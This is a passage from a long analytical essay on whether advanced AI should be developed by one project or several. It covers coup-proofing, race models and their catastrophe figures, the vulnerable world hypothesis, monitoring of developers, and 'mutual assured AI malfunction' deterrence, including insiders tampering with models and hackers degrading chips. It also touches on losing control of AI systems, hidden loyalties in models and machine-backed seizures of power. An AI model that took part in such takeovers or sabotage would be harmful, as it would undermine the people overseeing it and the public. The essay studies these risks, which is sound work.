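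Counterbalancing did not deter coup attempts. The risk of an attempt was higher in the year after a ruler created a new force, perhaps because soldiers resented losing money and status to it. De Bruin could not rule out that rulers created new forces because they already expected trouble. The risk rose after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but not after they created presidential guards or militarised police. An armed rival also made a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but one in 1965 led to war.

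*Coup-Proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement* cites a 2012 study by Powell that found a different pattern. Paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and their success, but the number of ground combat forces had no significant effect on either. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo wanted to see how De Bruin's results on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing.

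De Bruin's evidence supports an important claim in the multipolar case, that people resist a takeover when they expect to lose from it. That claim applies to companies and governments that own AI, but not necessarily to AI systems themselves. If a general replaced both the army and the presidential guard with obedient machines, the machines in the guard would have no jobs to lose. They would resist only if someone outside the general's control had set them up to, or still commanded them.

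*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats retaliation by the army as a significant risk for dictators who divide their forces, and timing as essential to success. A group of middle-sized countries that started building a rival to the leading AI projects might face a similar risk, because it might provoke the leader before the group could defend itself.

The comparison has limits, however. Counterbalancing protects whoever is already in power, including dictators, so it can prevent a seizure of power without protecting the public. De Bruin also notes that her work covers traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States, rather than leaders who extend their own power while in office.

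### Making small centres harder to conquer

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a way for weaker centres to survive without matching the strongest. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls for faster work on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. He gives the example of Switzerland, a decentralised country whose mountains helped it remain independent.

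*The Polarity Problem* shows how faster defence could help a follower survive an attack. In its timing model, an attack succeeds if it takes less time than the follower's lag plus its defence time. Suppose a follower is one month behind and needs two months to build a defence. An attack that takes two and a half months succeeds. If better technology halves the defence time, the follower is ready after two months and survives.

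Some defensive technology works by containing failures. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes seL4, the core of an operating system, which lets each program reach only the parts of the computer it has explicit permission to use. A hacker who takes over one program does not automatically control the rest. But many other tools, such as AI models that find software flaws, help attackers as well as defenders.

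Keeping the centres separate would take deliberate effort as well as defence. Buterin recalls that more than 70 per cent of Ethereum's network once ran on a single program, Prysm, so one bug could have affected most of it. The share fell below 45 per cent only after people in the Ethereum community encouraged others to switch. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, similarly credits the open internet to decisions by particular people, such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, at a time when large companies had strong incentives to close it. But one company still came to dominate search on the open web, so an open network may not be enough to keep power dispersed among the businesses built on it.

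Buterin also accepts that several centres of power might need a shared way to stop AI. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggests that if AI became dangerous enough, large AI computers could be designed to stop unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. Each approval would work on all of these computers, so nobody could use the system to switch off only a rival's.

### Comparable companies and independent states

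The case for several centres of power holds only if they are similar in strength, do not share the same weaknesses, can see what the others are doing, and are willing to resist. Today's leading AI companies are largely similar in strength. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored almost equally on Epoch AI's general index in October, and among the five developers whose compute use Epoch AI estimated, the largest used less than three times as much as the smallest.

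The companies are much less independent. All five are subject to American law, and TSMC makes most of the advanced chips they use. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents it compute, so Madison might have compared Anthropic to a judge whose salary depends on another branch of government.

States have the opposite problem. China has its own laws, AI developers and chip designers, so the US government can't order it into line as it might an American company, but China has far less compute than the United States. Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that rising defence spending could help smaller countries' AI industries grow and make it harder for one or two actors to dominate, though this has not yet happened in compute.

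Merging the leading Western developers would leave even fewer independent centres of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that centralisation is probably harmful overall because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain. It favours improving the design of whichever arrangement emerges over pushing for a single project or several.

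Rivals can test one another's public models and photograph data centres by satellite, but it is much harder for them to learn what a company does with an unreleased model, or who is giving the orders. Ukraine, for example, could not establish who had restricted its Starlink service.

Willingness to resist is the hardest condition to judge in advance, because each rival may wait for another to act. Game theorists call this the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose each rival gains 30 if a takeover is stopped and loses 10 by resisting, and one resister is enough to stop it. If the rivals can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each resists with a probability that makes resisting and waiting equally good on average for the others. The chance that nobody resists is then 11 per cent with two rivals and 23 per cent with four. In this model extra centres make domination more likely, because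 each centre's chance of not resisting rises from 33 to 69 per cent. The formula *q<sup>n</sup>* leaves this out because it treats *q* as fixed.

An AI developer may profit when a rival refuses a contract. When Anthropic would not accept the US Department of Defense's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours, though it said its contract contained similar limits. Developers could promise in advance not to take over work that another had refused as unlawful. But American courts can treat an agreement among competitors not to deal with a customer as an illegal boycott, so developers might need Congress to permit such a promise.

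## Races, shared dangers and the case for central control

Rival centres of power can protect people from a takeover because a would-be ruler has to overcome all of them. They offer no such protection against a catastrophe that any one of them could cause alone, such as releasing an engineered virus or losing control of a powerful AI system. If each of *n* actors has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

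$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 5 per cent, the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent with one actor, about 18.5 per cent with four and 64 per cent with twenty. Having four centres instead of one therefore nearly quadruples the risk of catastrophe, although in the most favourable calculation it cuts the risk of domination from 5 per cent to one in 160,000.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished two kinds of public good in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). His example of a *weakest-link* good is flood protection on a circular island where each citizen builds a dyke along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest dyke, so the smallest contribution determines how well everyone is protected. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one missile and a single hit saves the city. Resisting a takeover is a best-shot good if one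 determined rival is enough to stop it. Avoiding a catastrophe that any developer could cause is a weakest-link good, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

The best number of centres depends on how likely each kind of failure is. Suppose each centre has a 5 per cent chance of failing to resist a takeover and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of domination or catastrophe is about 6 per cent with one centre, 2.2 per cent with two and 3.9 per cent with four, so two would be best. If each centre's chance of causing a catastrophe is instead 5 per cent, one centre is slightly safer than two and much safer than four. Both comparisons assume that domination and catastrophe are equally bad, which people who fear one more than the other will dispute.

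Shared weaknesses also have the opposite effect here. If four developers rely on the same safety method, so that all fail or none do, the risk of catastrophe stays at 5 per cent.

### When teams cut corners to win

A developer that fears losing to a rival may spend less on safety, so *p* itself could rise with the number of competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

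A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

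$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI unsafe.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

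| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Four teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Four teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 60% | 19% | 36% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% | 23% | 39% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

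Adding more teams can sometimes reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. If *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. But Armstrong and colleagues think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and they generally recommend merging teams and building trust between them.

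### Later models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part. State *i*, with performance *k<sub>i</sub>*, beats state *j* with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* is how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. When small leads are decisive, states that learn they are close cut safety drastically, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, as it was in most of the table. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the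 atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Openness also helps when developers can respond to one another. The teams in the 2013 model can't, because they choose their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the most capable AI gets ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back out of self-interest without a government forcing them. At levels of danger between these, the firms may either race or hold back. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that resumes racing can build a larger lead before its rival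 reacts.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But countries would hold back only if each believed in the danger and feared it more than defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

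Firms might even race towards something they expect to be harmful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which extra competitors shift an industry's resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms that build it, yet they continue. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development, since a rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on each of them to race.

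*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and a common rule. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
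|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The starting risk of 75 per cent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. Comparing the rows is more informative than any single figure. If only one of three laboratories adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the risk falls only from 75 to 57 per cent.

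In Gan's model, laboratories race because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and because arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A common rule removes both reasons without merging the laboratories, so the model supports central rules much more than a single owner. But the rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent cuts capability research to less than a thousandth of compute, which is closer to stopping that research than slowing it. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would still leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

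Six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Even if every laboratory spent a quarter of its compute on safety, the risk would fall only to 54 per cent, partly because the laboratories would race faster in response.

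Gan finds that publishing all capability research immediately would also end the race, because no laboratory could get ahead. But it would give everyone else the same knowledge. That might be tolerable if the technology helped defenders more than attackers, and disastrous if it helped attackers more.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about his 2019 paper, quotes his main example, in which physicists discover that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could hardly confiscate all the world's glass and metal to prevent this.

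Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have many different motives. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* gives his threshold for devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

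If enough people can use such a weapon, someone probably will, even if each person is very unlikely to. If all 8 billion people could make one, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one use that year would be 99.97 per cent. Deterrence works when the weapon is held by a few governments that want to survive, but it can't work on everyone.

The case for concentrated enforcement follows from this. If advanced AI could design cheap weapons of this kind, someone would have to stop most people from running it without restrictions. Controlling the ingredients of each weapon might require inspectors in every laboratory, so controlling the AI could be easier. The enforcer would have to act early, because nobody can recall a published model, and have enough power to overcome anyone who resisted. Individual states could do some of this policing within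 their borders, but unrestricted AI in the worst-policed state could still endanger the others.

Bostrom does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, and he acknowledges that the solution could be dangerous. As an example of what thorough policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for forbidden activity. A government could use the same system to find its opponents as easily as it could find people making bombs.

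The urn also misrepresents research in one respect, because scientists don't draw inventions blindly. They can often foresee that a line of work is dangerous, and funders can pay for vaccines before they pay for better ways to modify viruses. This foresight is a good reason to try less drastic measures first, but it doesn't help if a dangerous discovery comes as a surprise or if one country pursues dangerous work anyway.

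### Whether defence can spread as easily as attack

Buterin proposes spreading defensive technology so that many small centres can protect themselves from such dangers without a powerful enforcer. This is more plausible for protecting computers than for protecting people's bodies.

In cybersecurity, defenders can examine their own code before they release it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a competition in 2025 in which AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 a task. Attackers can use the same skills, but a well-tested program has fewer flaws for them to find.

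Installing software fixes takes much longer than writing them. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, and AI makes this faster. Old industrial equipment may never receive a fix.

Governments can give defenders a head start. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts asked for 90 days. Thirty days may be enough to find many flaws, but the hospitals that WannaCry hit had not protected themselves even with twice as long.

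Biology looks worse for defenders. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of the delay came from trials and manufacturing, which AI has so far shortened much less than design. AI may also help attackers with practical knowledge. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems, although answering written questions is much easier than growing a virus.

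Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that the companies' screening software often missed them. The team helped update the software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. But even good screening software won't stop an attacker who can find one supplier that doesn't use it.

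Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could protect buildings against many diseases without anyone having to identify the attacker, and they give their owners no power over others. But they take years to install widely, so even if spreading defences works in the long run, there could be a period when restricting the most dangerous capabilities is safer than sharing them.

### Who would hold the keys

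An obvious way to end a race and restrict dangerous capabilities is to have a single project develop the most advanced AI. That project could still cause a catastrophe. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, even though the Soviet Union was one of the world's most closely policed states. Someone would also have to decide who may use the project's AI and for what.

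Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies gradually take over the largest training runs and carry them out at heavily secured sites. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would check each country's regulation, and only countries that met its standards could import advanced chips. Belfield says chips could be easier to control than nuclear materials, because each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

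The allied governments and their partner companies would control the project. Their developers would stop racing one another, and the models would be harder to steal. But the members could withhold the benefits from everyone else, and the United States would have the most influence over the project and the chips. If it also dominated the agency, it could use safety inspections to watch rivals and refuse them chips for political reasons. Belfield thinks an allied project would be more legitimate than one run by a single state or by large technology companies. That seems right, provided the allies could outvote the United States.

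The US government, and largely the president, would probably control a single Western project without such a partnership. Forethought expects such a project to reduce racing between Western companies, though regulation could also reduce it somewhat, and teams inside the project might still compete. Competing companies have reasons to expose one another's mistakes and to show customers that their own AI is safe, and a merger would remove those reasons.

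It is unclear how a single American project would affect a race with China. Pooling compute could lengthen America's lead and give it time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or be provoked into acting earlier, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to slow down. The effect on theft is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would be a more valuable target.

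Forethought objects to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. Outsiders would have worse access to advanced AI, and fewer independent experts could detect a hidden loyalty in the project's models. The government would also be more closely involved in one project than it could be in several, because there is only one president. The project's designers could let companies sell access to its models and limit what the project may do, but officials could later reverse those choices, whereas a company that competes for customers has to keep selling to survive.

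Forethought's arguments are mostly qualitative, and it tentatively prefers several projects on the condition that regulators can control a race between them. If regulation fails and the danger from racing is even roughly as high as Gan's figures, a single project could be the better choice despite the risk of a coup.

An international project would give control to several governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers this option and includes a draft treaty. If China joined, the project could ease the race that a Western merger might make worse, and no single president could direct it. But much would depend on the voting rules. When governments founded the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, votes depended on investment, and the American member had 61 per cent of them. If every country had an equal vote, the states that supplied most of the chips might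 refuse to join. Giving each large power a veto could leave the project unable to act, or the large powers could agree to use it against everyone else.

In 1946 the United States proposed similar control of nuclear energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the plan failed. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One important difference is that a stolen copy of an AI model works, while someone who steals bomb plans still needs uranium or plutonium.

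A public laboratory could also work alongside private ones instead of replacing them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that a cautious public project improves safety in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more careful. A public laboratory without a monopoly would also be less useful for a would-be ruler to capture.

### Watching many developers from one place

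Developers could remain separate while a central body monitored the activities that endanger everyone. Suppose four developers each independently have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and inspectors prevent nine in ten of these catastrophes. Each developer's risk falls to 0.5 per cent, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe falls from 18.5 to 2.0 per cent, below the 5 per cent risk of a single project without inspectors. A single project with equally good inspectors would be safer still, at 0.5 per cent, but its inspectors would have no comparable project to judge it against and would face a much more powerful organisation.

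Under the monitoring Belfield describes, developers would tell the government before starting a very large training run. Auditors would receive anonymous reports on how data centres used their chips, and could send random chips a mathematical problem that they could solve in time only if they weren't busy with something else. Auditors would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing. A body with only this information could detect a secret training run without acquiring the AI itself.

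Better training methods make monitoring harder every year. If they keep getting about three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres or accept that the capability will spread. Monitoring large sites therefore only delays the spread, which is useful mainly if people use the time to build defences.

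Inspectors who can stop a training run have more power than those who can only observe, and the most dangerous arrangement also lets inspectors use the models. The United States already has some central testing. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate their models before release. The June executive order goes further by giving officials early access to help defend computer networks. At METR's pace of progress, 30 days of early access would put officials ahead by a factor of about 1.2 in the length of tasks AI can do, and the 90 days in earlier drafts would have put them ahead by a factor of about 1.8. Officials could regain this lead with every new model.

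In September 2026 a group of advocates urged President Trump to publish the framework behind the order and objected to giving the government priority access through a confidential process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Their objection is strong, because outsiders who don't know the rules can't tell whether officials are testing a model or using it for something else. A developer could publish those rules without revealing anything about how its models work.

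American inspectors would also have no oversight of Chinese developers, and if any developer could cause a catastrophe, it might begin in either country. Gan's common rule has the same gap because it covers only domestic laboratories. An inspectorate covering both countries would require each government to let in people it suspected of spying, or to trust equipment that the other had helped design.

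## War, deterrence and collusion among several powers

Several centres of power can restrain a would-be ruler only while they stay separate and at peace. They have to manage this themselves, because no common authority can, for example, order the United States or China to admit the other's inspectors. They could fail by fighting one another, or by cooperating so closely that they dominate everyone else.

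### Two powers, many or one

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two great powers keep the peace better than many. Each knows who its main rival is, and each is so much stronger than its allies that it can survive losing an ally. With more powers, a state may leave others to stop an aggressor, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped to do in the 1930s. It may also follow an ally into war, as several states did in 1914. Waltz expected two powers to overreact to small crises, but thought this less dangerous than misjudging who would fight.

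Karl Deutsch and David Singer took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, published the same year. Two powers have one relationship between them, while five have ten. The extra relationships give each state more partners that it would rather not alienate. They also divide its attention, so that each of five powers can give any one rival only a quarter of it on average. Deutsch and Singer thought a quarrel needed a minimum amount of attention to grow into a war.

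However, each added power creates more pairs that could fight. If each pair has an independent 1 per cent chance of going to war in a given year, the risk of at least one war is 1 per cent with two powers and 9.6 per cent with five, which form ten pairs. Five powers are therefore safer than two only if having more rivals makes each pair about ten times less likely to fight. Deutsch and Singer also expected multipolar systems to break down in the long run as powers disappeared, though they thought a world of two hostile blocs was even less stable.

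After the Soviet collapse, William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American dominance favoured peace, because no state was strong enough to fight for the lead. Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that a dominant power still fights weaker states, which no longer have another great power to protect them. He calculated that the two decades after the Cold War made up less than 10 per cent of American history but more than 25 per cent of the country's time at war.

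The world since 1991 has not been strictly unipolar, because other nations and corporations could still check the US government, as Bales (2025) points out in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. This period therefore provides little evidence of how a state with no possible opponents would behave.

### What the records of past wars show

In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared inequality in the great powers' resources with how much those powers fought between 1820 and 1965. Greater inequality went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. Edward Mansfield (1992) found that wars involving major powers were most common when power was moderately concentrated. Ted Hopf (1991) studied sixteenth-century Europe, which by his count had several great powers until 1521 and then two. The amount of war hardly changed, and he concluded that the ease of attacking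 mattered more than the number of powers.

Researchers have few separate cases to work with. The Cold War is the only clear modern period with two great powers, and it began just as nuclear weapons appeared, so nobody can tell which of the two kept the peace. It might also have been luck. Between 1815 and 1945 great powers fought one another in at least six wars, or about one every 22 years. If wars had kept breaking out at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 45 years of the Cold War would have been

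$$e^{-45/22} \approx 0.13$$

A 13 per cent chance of no war between great powers is too high to rule out luck as the explanation for the peace since 1945. Some researchers count the Korean War as a great-power war because American and Chinese troops fought each other, and the chance of at most one such war was 39 per cent. Aaron Clauset (2018) calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

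These studies give little reason to prefer any particular number of powers. The theory of why states fight suggests that how fast their relative strength is changing matters more than how many there are.

### Why a declining state may attack

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon said one reason they do not always agree on such a division is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it.

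Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do each of them damage worth 10. One state is declining, and has a 50 per cent chance of winning today but will have only a 20 per cent chance in five years.

| Outcome | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| The rising state keeps a promise to share | 45 | 55 |
| The states bargain again in five years | about 20 | about 80 |

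Both states prefer the promise to war. But in five years the declining state could threaten only a war that it would probably lose, so the rising state would have no reason to give it more than about 20. Knowing this, the declining state attacks today. In general, attacking pays if

$$p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{later}} > c$$

where each *p* is the declining state's chance of winning and *c* is its cost of war as a share of the stake. Here the difference is 0.3, so it gains by attacking if war costs it less than 30.

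The rising state could prevent the war by handing over something it can't later take back, such as territory, or by growing more slowly. A slow shift in power is less dangerous because the rising state can compensate its rival at each step, while the rival can still fight.

In 1914 German generals wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming, which they expected in about 1917. But states often have a motive to attack a rival before it grows stronger and don't act on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

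### A rival close to decisive AI

AI could cause a larger and faster shift than Russian rearmament. Suppose a state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a conflict today, and that this would fall to 5 per cent if its rival completed a decisive AI system. It doesn't know how close the rival is, and puts the probability that the system is nearly ready at *π*. By waiting, it loses 45*π* on average, so it should act if

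$$45\pi > c$$

If acting meant a conventional war with a loss of 30, the state would attack only if it were more than 67 per cent sure. If it could stop the project by sabotage with a loss of 5, it would act if it were more than 11 per cent sure. A nuclear war would bring a loss of more than 45, so the state would not start one even if it were certain.

Easy sabotage makes open war less likely but mistaken attacks more likely. A state that attacks on a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a powerful private model will be wrong four times out of five. The rival can't easily reassure it, because showing that its public models are weak doesn't prove that its private ones are. Debs and Monteiro (2014) cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a war over a weapons programme that turned out not to exist.

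Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping each side unsure whether it is ahead. This uncertainty may restrain a leader, but it could provoke a follower that fears it is about to lose everything. Waiting for better evidence would help, but a state that expects rapid progress may think it has no time to wait.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state racing for a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. Its rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not start.

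*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly severe actions a state could take against a rival's AI development. The state would begin by spying on the rival's developers. It could then sabotage their work covertly, for example by having insiders tamper with a model or hackers make its chips fail more often. The more severe steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper considers missile strikes probably unnecessary. It also argues that building data centres underground to protect them from missiles would be impractical, since construction could take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still reach them.

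Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that this kind of deterrence already exists, but that states need to maintain it. They say rivals should agree on what each step of the ladder means, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war, and should build large data centres far from cities. Rivals should also agree not to fortify the data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. An AI inspector might examine a developer's code and report only whether the developer was breaking the rules, without revealing any secrets.

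Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals who monitor visible signs such as chips and data centres may miss a better algorithm. Faster projects are also harder to catch. If spies have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project, it has a 51 per cent chance of staying hidden for three months but only a 7 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year (0.8<sup>12</sup>). *Superintelligence Strategy* counters that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service their staff use. That is a fair point about companies today, but a government that planned to seize a monopoly would probably guard its project much better.

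Even a well-informed state must decide what it will not tolerate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, proposes drawing the line at AI that does AI research without people. But developers may cross that line gradually. AI has contributed to a doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic, which shows how hard it would be to say when the line had been crossed. A state that set its limit early might attack an ordinary company, while one that set it late might face a rival already able to defend itself.

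Researchers at RAND were among the first to discuss another weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, so two states that do nothing stay at peace. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, at a target inside another nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals will have reasons to sabotage one another whether or not anyone proposes it, so agreeing on the rules in advance is safer. This is a good argument for agreeing on rules, but it doesn't show that sabotage would deter rivals.

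Sabotage deters only if the victim knows about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer that blames bad luck will try again, and if it discovers the sabotage it may retaliate.

Nuclear history suggests that sabotage mostly just delays a programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. An AI developer could recover faster than either country if it still had a copy of its model and enough chips to run it.

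MAIM is therefore most credible against a large, slow project that depends on a few visible data centres. It would also give every capable state a veto, and the more states that had one, the greater the chance of a mistaken attack.

### When the powers combine

Powers may avoid war with one another by harming others. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance among themselves through the partitions of Poland in 1772, 1793 and 1795, after which Poland no longer existed as a state. The three remained separate centres of power, but this did not protect the Poles.

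Economists study the same problem in cartels. Suppose *n* firms share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a pound in the next period is worth *δ* pounds today, loyalty pays when

$$\frac{1/n}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

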